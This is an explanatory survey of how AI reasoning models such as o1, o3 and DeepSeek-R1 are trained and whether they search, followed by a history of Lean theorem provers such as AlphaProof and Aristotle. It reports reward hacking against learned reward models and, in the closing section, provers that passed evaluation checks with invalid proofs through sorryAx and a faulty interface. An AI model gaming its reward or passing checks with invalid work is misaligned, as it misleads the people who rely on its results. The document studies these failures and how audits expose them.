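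OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, credited reinforcement learning with teaching the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single answer to each, 83% by majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers to choose one. OpenAI therefore used best-of-n sampling on top of o1 in at least one published test. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the ordinary product also used search.

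Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, changed his mind within three months about whether o1 searches at test time. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects just after the release, he wrote that o1 was running a search while answering the user. He suggested that it was trained with process rewards and that, at test time, a verifier chose among candidates for each next step. In December 2024 he argued the opposite in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. OpenAI's best-known graph showed accuracy rising with test-time compute, which seemed to require an adjustable setting, such as the width of a search. Lambert showed how to draw the same graph without one, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by how many tokens the model happened to write, and plotting the accuracy of each group.

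Lambert had seen his model Tülu 3 start to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" when he trained it for too long with only a reward for correct answers. An AlphaZero-style search would need a language model that reliably writes one step at a time, branches at each step and has each branch checked, and he doubted that anyone could do this with something as messy as language. His reconstruction was plausible, but he had no inside knowledge, and he still guessed that OpenAI used language models to find errors in the middle of failed solutions.

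### Chollet's conjecture about o3

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. François Chollet had designed the ARC-AGI test, in which the solver works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that o3 scored up to 87.5% on unpublished tasks. He thought that ordinary language models retrieve and apply memorized patterns, and that this could not explain o3's score. He conjectured that o3 searches over possible chains of thought "in a fashion perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search", presumably guided by an evaluator model. He marked this as speculation, based mainly on the number of tokens o3 used, which could reach tens of millions for a single task.

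ARC Prize published the totals, from which one can work out the length of each sample:

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

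Lambert replied the same day in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He estimated from the price that o3 had written about 80 million tokens per task, far too many for one chain of thought. But that is about 78,000 tokens for each of 1,024 samples, or about 55,000 by ARC Prize's own totals, and one model can write that much in a single stream. He concluded that o3 had probably answered each task 1,024 times independently and returned the most common answer, and that the only evidence for a tree search was hearsay.

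The first two rows of the table fit Lambert's account well, because the samples stayed the same length when their number rose 170-fold. The public tasks fit less well, since the samples there were half as long in the larger run, which neither his account nor Chollet's obviously predicts. Token counts also can't show whether the system took a vote over 1,024 answers or used an evaluator model to rank them, so Lambert's arithmetic doesn't rule out that part of Chollet's conjecture.

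*o3 oh my*, a collection of reactions to the preview, quotes the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who supported Lambert's main point by describing o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and o3 as the result of scaling up that training. Lambert later said in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* that training computation increased about tenfold. The reinforcement learning and the 1,024 samples are documented, but the vote is Lambert's inference, and nobody has produced evidence of tree search. OpenAI has told ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 is not the version Chollet tested.

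### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), so the debate no longer depended on guesses about OpenAI. The paper appeared in *Nature* that September after peer review. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. In the most informative experiment, it applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model, without any human examples of reasoning, to produce R1-Zero.

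The reward came from fixed rules. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known answer and gave 1 if they matched and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether an ordinary written proof is correct. They also used no learned reward model for reasoning problems, because they had seen models exploit such reward models in long training runs.

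The learning rule is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Take a group of four answers, two of them correct, and ignore the reward for format. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. Training makes every token in the correct answers somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong answers somewhat less likely. Other groups of four give different advantages:

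| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A correct answer thus counts for more when the model rarely gets the question right. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group because no answer is better than the others. In the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert reports that many developers now discard such groups and choose questions that the model gets right about 20% to 80% of the time.

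GRPO then adjusts the model to increase

average over i of min[ρ(i) · A(i), clip(ρ(i), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A(i)] − β · KL.

Here ρ(i) is the probability of answer i under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping removes any benefit from making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely. The KL divergence penalizes movement away from a reference model, much as the prior restrains AlphaZero's search. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a whole run.

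This rule is close to the one DeepMind used in 2016 to improve AlphaGo's policy network by self-play, and it likewise gives every step the same credit. If a correct answer contains a blunder that the model later fixed, training reinforces both the blunder and the correction. The group mean serves as a value function only for the start of the answer, not for any later state. It estimates the expected reward for a question by averaging the rewards of several sampled answers, much as Go programs once evaluated positions with random playouts.

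### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer per problem. Majority voting raised the final accuracy to 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, both answer length and accuracy jumped.

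The longer answers contained more checking and more changes of approach. At one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Guo and colleagues include an answer from an intermediate version of the model that breaks off halfway through an equation, mentions an "aha moment" and starts again from the original problem. They attribute such behavior to the reward alone.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) qualified this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, finding that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in length to the usual version of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −1/1,000 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −1/10,000 if it has 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short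 ones. Longer chains did help R1-Zero, but their length is only a rough measure of useful thinking.

R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but followed instructions far better. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects these training choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. DeepSeek still needed learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

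### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek had tried both earlier methods. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the model being trained can exploit a learned score, a problem called reward hacking, so developers must keep retraining the reward model. Guo and colleagues found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation during large-scale training.

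While developing R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried a tree search modeled on AlphaZero's. They prompted the model to split its answer into marked steps, searched over these steps with a value model, and trained both models on the solutions the search found. Because text has so many possible continuations, they limited how far the search could expand each node, and it then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train a value model accurate enough to guide every step, so repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model as they had in Go.

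Long chains of thought are hard for a value model to evaluate because the reasoning model may later contradict or correct what it has written. An early mistake is therefore weaker evidence that the final answer will be wrong than it would be in a short solution. In Go, by contrast, a lost position usually stays lost against a competent opponent.

Guo and colleagues say that their failures do not show that these methods cannot work, and others have kept trying. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts Monte Carlo tree search into the training loop, with rewards for verified answers. Each node adds 256 tokens, so a budget of 16,384 tokens allows up to 64 expansions along one path. Longer nodes narrowed the tree, so the search found correct solutions less often. The paper reports the best mathematics results to date for a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters, using less than a fifth of the computation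 of prolonged ordinary training. The method may still not work at DeepSeek's larger scale, where the earlier attempts failed.

The argument for searching during training is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, could find moves that its network would hardly ever have proposed.

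### Whether a chain of thought is a search

R1 does no explicit search when it answers, because no program saves alternatives or returns to them. But the text it generates can record a search. For example, if the task is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, a model might write 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, write that 25 is unused, and then start again with 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32. This single stream of text contains two attempts and the reason for abandoning the first.

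Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stream of Search* that a network can learn to do the search itself. They wrote out the steps of simple search programs on number puzzles as text, including dead ends, and trained a small language model on these records. It solved considerably more puzzles than the same model trained only on perfect solutions. *o1 a technical primer* similarly describes o1 as doing implicit search through a chain of thought.

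Reasoning models learn to check their work and backtrack without seeing records of search programs, and Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what a model needs beforehand for this to happen. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* compares two models of 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, given the same reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers showed Llama a few examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, but meaningless filler of the same length did not help. This is good evidence that checking and backtracking help models reach correct answers,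 at least in puzzles where checking is easy. It also suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens these behaviours rather than creating them from nothing.

A chain of thought still lacks the visit counts and averages that make AlphaZero's search dependable. A reasoning model has only its own text to guide it, and the same network proposes and judges each step. However, the model can adjust the length of its reasoning to the problem. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

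R1 explores unevenly. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance and repeated itself less than ordinary language models, but it tried more combinations that failed than people or o1 did. Guo and colleagues report that R1 sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. At least one of 64 independent attempts was right on 90.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for a single attempt, which suggests that a single chain does not search thoroughly.

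The DeepSeek-R1 paper argues that sampling cannot replace reasoning that backtracks, because a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. But GPT-4o is a different model from R1, with different training, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of backtracking.

### New abilities or likelier ones

Researchers measure a model's range by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If someone samples n answers and c are correct, the estimate is

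pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in ten, for instance, pass@5 is 0.5.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually solved more.

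An invented example shows how this can happen. The base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first problem in 60% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only the first. AlphaGo's self-play network had narrowed its choices in a similar way.

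One reply is that with a large k, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, which counts a correct answer only if another language model also judges the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models at every k on the AIME. This result depends on the judging model, which can be wrong.

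Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some logic puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems than the starting model, as Yue and colleagues had found.

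DeepSeek's results fit both sides. Its small models gained little from reinforcement learning and its larger ones gained a great deal, which suggests that the base model must already contain something to strengthen. V3-Base's training data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of its reasoning habits may have come from there. To rule this out, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates o1. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions. This shows that large gains are possible without o1's outputs to copy, but both sides predict higher accuracy on single attempts. For a smaller model, imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% after its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's answers.

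Lambert's lecture still lists the question as open. The evidence suggests that short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add some that sampling would almost never find. The difference may not matter much to a user who asks once, but it matters a great deal for whether this training could go far beyond human examples, as AlphaZero's did.

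### Look-ahead inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network might also look ahead without writing anything down. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They took the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without its programmed search, and gave it puzzles that a weaker network got wrong. The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. When the researchers replaced the activity on the square where Leela would move after the opponent's reply, the network became much worse at choosing its immediate move. Changes to most other squares had little effect. A simple classifier correctly predicted that future square from the network's activity in 92% of cases.

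The puzzles were tactical, with more or less forced replies, so the result shows that Leela represents and uses a future move, but not that it weighs many alternatives. Diogo Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*. He found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and some signs that it considers more than one line, though how far it looks ahead varied greatly with the position.

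The case is stronger in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that DeepMind had designed to run the same layers several times before each move. It had no programmed search and was given no model of the puzzle. The researchers could read from its internal state the route it was about to take and the direction in which it would push each box. The network formed these plans over several passes, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and dropped parts that led nowhere. When the researchers edited a plan, the network followed the edited version.

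The evidence for internal planning is thinner in language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the second line began, the network already represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". It had chosen an ending and written towards it, over a single line of verse. Nobody has shown that a reasoning model runs anything like a tree search within a single forward pass.

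### The return of the value model

GRPO's success suggested that reasoning models did not need a value network. Later work showed that the trouble lay partly in how developers had used it. The older method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, trains a value network V alongside the policy and computes a separate advantage for every token t:

A(t) = Σ λ^k · [r(t+k) + V(t+k+1) − V(t+k)], summed over k from 0 to the end of the answer.

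This is the temporal-difference idea from TD-Gammon, with the same λ. If λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out and leave the final reward minus V(t). If λ is 0.95, the usual setting, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The training signal for the early part of a long answer then comes nearly entirely from the value network's estimates, which are poor at first. When Guo and colleagues tested a smaller model on MATH problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 and almost as well with λ at 1. They preferred GRPO because it avoids tuning λ and doesn't need a second network about as large as the first. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early public replication of R1-Zero, used plain PPO with λ at 1, according to Lambert's lecture.

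In *VAPO* (2025), a team at ByteDance trained the value network on the starting model's answers before using it to update the policy, and set λ closer to 1 for longer answers. Starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, VAPO reached about 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's run on the same model and 50% for the best earlier method without a value network. VAPO's score fell to 11% when the value network was not trained first. The method also includes several other changes, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the value network. But the result shows that a value network can learn useful values for long chains of thought.

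VAPO needs its value network only during training. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses one while the model answers. Its method is a form of beam search in which each move is a long block of text. The reasoning model writes several blocks, a value model estimates from each how likely the chain of reasoning is to end in a correct answer, and the program continues from the best. The program runs several such searches and chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the value model's estimates. The value model is trained only on whether complete chains ended correctly, so developers don't have to define or label individual steps. Those two tasks were the subject of two of DeepSeek's three objections to process reward models. The method matched the accuracy of majority voting with less computation.

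### Reasoning in parallel

Commercial developers have mostly chosen to run several chains of thought at once. *Claude's Extended Thinking*, published by Anthropic in February 2025, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the equivalent of 256 independent answers to each graduate-level science question, and a learned scoring model picked one. This raised its score from 78.2% to 84.8%, though Anthropic did not offer the feature in the product. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 pro, released in August 2025, uses parallel test-time compute.

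The best-known example is Google's Gemini Deep Think, which Google says explores many possible solutions at the same time and can revise or combine them before it answers. In July 2025 an advanced version solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Google attributed this to parallel thinking and to new reinforcement learning on multi-step problems. It did not say how many lines of reasoning the system follows, how it combines them or whether a learned value function, like the one in AlphaZero, decides which to continue.

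Developers of open models disclose more than developers of closed ones. Lambert's lecture covers open releases up to April 2026, when DeepSeek previewed its V4 models. It lists majority voting and models that select among finished answers as ways to use extra computation at test time, but it does not list tree search. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 instead divide a task among swarms of agents that work in parallel but do not necessarily compete. The developers of the leading closed models may use other methods, but they have disclosed too little about their training and parallel modes for outsiders to tell.

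## Theorem provers that kept the tree search, 2024–2026

Programs cannot easily check ordinary written proofs, which DeepSeek left out of R1's training, but they can check proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant in which every definition and step has an exact meaning. Lean provides most of what AlphaZero's search relied on in Go: exact rules, a known result for each move and a definite outcome at the end. Several groups have therefore built theorem provers around that search, which has worked better in Lean than in ordinary text.

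### Proof as a game for one player

A position in this game consists of the goals that remain and the facts available for proving them. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the goals. For example, if the goal is to show that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n, the induction tactic replaces it with two goals, the formula for n = 0 and the formula for n + 1 given that it holds for n. Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks that every logical step in the completed proof is valid.

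Theorem proving differs from Go in several ways. It has no opponent, so a program cannot generate training games by playing itself and needs a supply of statements to prove. Tactics are pieces of text, so nobody can list all the legal ones. A single tactic can also create several goals, and the program has to prove all of them.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. The prover receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. Suppose tactic A leaves two goals that need 3 and 5 more tactics, and tactic B leaves one goal that needs 7. AlphaProof counts A as 1 + 5 = 6 steps and B as 1 + 7 = 8, so A is better. Adding up all the tactics would give 9 for A and 8 for B, which would favour B. Counting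 only the longest branch encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

### How AlphaProof searches

A transformer with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search uses AlphaZero's selection rule, after converting the estimated number of steps T into a score:

Q = γ^(T − 1).

If γ is 0.98, for example, a tactic that finishes the goal scores 1 and one that begins a ten-step proof scores 0.83. When a tactic has created several goals, the search uses 1 − Q to select the unproved goal that looks hardest, because if that goal is impossible, any work on the others is wasted. This resembles Shannon's minimax in that the program picks the best tactic assuming it will face the hardest of the resulting goals.

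AlphaProof avoids the limit on continuations that had hampered DeepSeek's tree search over text. It starts with a few tactics at each position and has the network write more as the search returns there. It does so whenever

n ≤ C · N^α,

where n is the number of batches written so far and N is the number of visits. With C = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a position gets its second, third and fourth batches after 47, 148 and 290 visits. Lean discards the tactics that fail, and the program merges those that lead to the same goals. AlphaProof also never has to commit to a move, as a Go player must, so it can keep one tree for the whole attempt and return to any earlier position.

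The value network can still be wrong, as KataGo's was. Overrating a position in Go can lose the game, but a program that overrates a goal in Lean wastes computation and can then try another line. The Lean kernel will still reject a false proof.

### Eighty million statements

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each problem multiple times, producing about 80 million formal statements.

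Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time. Even a wrong translation is a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove it. The training program favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, and allowed longer searches after failures.

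The network then learned to imitate the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, and to predict the number of steps left. This is expert iteration, though the network trains on completed proofs instead of visit counts, which AlphaZero used. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one chip running for a day), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions had not reached that level even with far longer searches.

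### Learning during the test

AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning on problems that search cannot solve. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. It bases new variants on the promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of AlphaProof then repeats the earlier training loop using only these variants and the target. Unlike a longer search, this changes the network that guides the tree search. In Millidge's terms, it is amortized optimization for a single problem.

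DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three collections of problems: miniF2F, mostly from secondary-school competitions; 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs; and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Average computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
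| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues present test-time training as a way to find proofs that more search would not. The table only partly supports this, because test-time training, in the last row, used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in computation added about 4 percentage points with search and then about 5 with test-time training. These rates are roughly the same, but the table does not show what search alone would have achieved with 500 TPU-days.

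With test-time training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that its systems had reached silver-medal standard at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. One of these was the sixth problem, the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, to solve the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state such problems. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the proofs by the official rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

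People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each one it solved, far longer than contestants get. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini first proposed 500 candidate answers. In searches of up to ten minutes each, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem, 98% to the second, and only 7% to the sixth.

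### What later provers kept

Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle* (2025), solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with machine-checked proofs, a gold-medal-level result. It kept AlphaProof's learned policy and value function, treatment of split goals and test-time training, but used a model with over 200 billion parameters. Because different sequences of tactics often lead to the same goals, Aristotle merges the duplicates and runs Monte Carlo graph search on the resulting graph instead of searching a tree.

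Aristotle also trains its value function differently from AlphaProof. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its network learns only from goals that ended in a proof or disproof. Aristotle adds nearby goals that it disproved or could not prove after a long effort, which gives its value function examples of the dead ends that a search has to recognize.

Aristotle's larger addition is reasoning in ordinary language. It writes a hidden chain of thought before each tactic. An outer program has a language model draft an informal proof, break it into lemmas and translate these into Lean. The search tries to prove the lemmas, and the language model revises the list based on which ones failed. At test time, Aristotle trains on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas, whereas AlphaProof trains on variants of the problem written by Gemini. One informal proof at the IMO confused a sequence that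 decreases at some point with one that always decreases, but Aristotle repaired the argument while translating it into Lean.

BFS-Prover-V2 kept less of AlphaZero. It uses best-first search, which always continues from the most promising unfinished position, and it does not split goals into separate branches. The first BFS-Prover paper had argued that best-first search could outperform Monte Carlo tree search when the policy is a large pretrained model and there is no learned value function. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites a miniF2F score of 86.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2, and 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro plans the proof.

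Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, rebuilt AlphaProof's method on a small scale and released the data, code and weights. Their model, NanoProof, has 1 billion parameters and was trained from scratch, with reinforcement learning taking 45 hours on four accelerators. It solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts per problem. They estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation in total, including 500 TPU-days of test-time training per problem. The estimate leaves out the computation used to translate NanoProof's 97,000 training problems, which came from an existing collection.

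Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe another open version, which runs the search inside Lean. Its model, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters and started from a Qwen language model. A separate model with 8 billion parameters finds relevant theorems in Mathlib. Reap solved 79.9% of miniF2F with 32 searches per problem, which took about 24 minutes per problem on one A100 GPU. Its reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-days. By the chips' rated speeds, AlphaProof's main training run used about 4,000 times as much computation, which helps explain how AlphaProof scored 96.3% with only 2 TPU-minutes per problem.

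As training went on, Reap's proofs needed fewer tactics and relied more on useful intermediate results. But individual tactics also came to combine several operations and calls to automatic solvers in one command. Reap's scoring may have encouraged this change, because it counts each tactic as one unit however much work Lean does inside it. The number of tactics is therefore only a rough measure of a proof's length.

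### Steps against whole proofs

Many provers don't use tree search to choose tactics. Their language models write a chain of thought and then a complete Lean proof, which Lean checks. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which also reached gold-medal level in 2025, revises whole proofs in response to Lean's feedback. OpenAI's reasoning model and Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the same level with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges graded. Tree search was therefore not necessary for gold, though the systems that used Lean produced machine-checkable proofs.

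On miniF2F, small models of both kinds get similar scores:

| System | Method | Parameters | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Tree search | 1 billion | 16 | 50.8% |
| Reap | Tree search | 1.7 billion | 32 | 79.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | Whole proofs | 1.7 billion | 32 | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 7 billion | 32 | 75.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 8 billion | 32 | 84.6% |

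An attempt means something different for each kind of prover. One attempt by Reap is a search with up to 8,192 simulations, while one by Goedel-Prover is a single long text. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large language models given the same computation.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, compared the two approaches using the same language model and the same number of complete proofs. Their tree search works on plans written in ordinary language. At each node, the model proposes four next steps for the plan and writes several whole proofs based on each. A step's reward is the share of those proofs that Lean accepts plus a score from a critic language model. The search uses UCT, the rule from 2006, to choose where to search next.

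With Goedel-Prover-V2 and 256 proofs per problem, search raised the miniF2F score from 84.7% to 87.1%. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 Putnam problems, search solved 26 with 32 proofs per problem, while independent attempts solved 18, though these figures come from a single run. Search also used about a third fewer tokens. Part of the benefit came from using early results to guide later proposals. Four rounds of four proposals solved 84.2% of miniF2F, while sixteen proposals made at once solved 82.1%.

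### Invalid proofs that passed the check

The same experiments produced a larger improvement that was partly false. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so that work can continue on the rest, and fills the gap with sorryAx, an axiom that can prove any statement. Evaluation programs usually accept a proof if it compiles and they find no "sorry". DeepSeek's researchers had already reported that their 7-billion-parameter prover sometimes passed this check with incomplete proofs by using a tactic that searches Mathlib for suggestions. In certain conditions, the tactic left sorryAx in the proof without the usual warning.

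Vamshi and Yang therefore had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. On PutnamBench, the audit changed DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results considerably:

| Method | Proofs per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

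With independent attempts, quadrupling the number of proofs appeared to solve five more problems but actually solved only one more. At the larger budget, tree search produced 19 invalid solutions and independent attempts produced 8, but these made up similar shares of their results, 43% and 44% respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference in numbers to the search. However, the search's reward counted these proofs as successes, so it could direct further attempts towards the plans that produced them. Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from the two other models they tested, and none from DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or on two collections of physics problems.

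NanoProof exposed a different fault, in an older version of the interface through which it ran Lean. The interface did not have the kernel check what each tactic had filled in. The prover found 12 invalid proofs of miniF2F problems that the interface accepted but Lean rejected when it checked them as ordinary files. Kripner and Straka corrected the interface and now check every finished proof separately. AlphaProof already had a similar safeguard, which runs each proof through standard Lean and confirms that it uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

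In both cases the kernel's rules were sound, but the reward came from a chain of programs around the kernel, and the provers found gaps in that chain. Gwern's argument about unlimited search implies that a search that runs long enough will converge on whatever the checking program accepts, including invalid proofs. Such gaps are easier to close than errors in a learned score. One command exposes every proof that rests on sorryAx, whereas training KataGo against ring attacks left it open to new ones.

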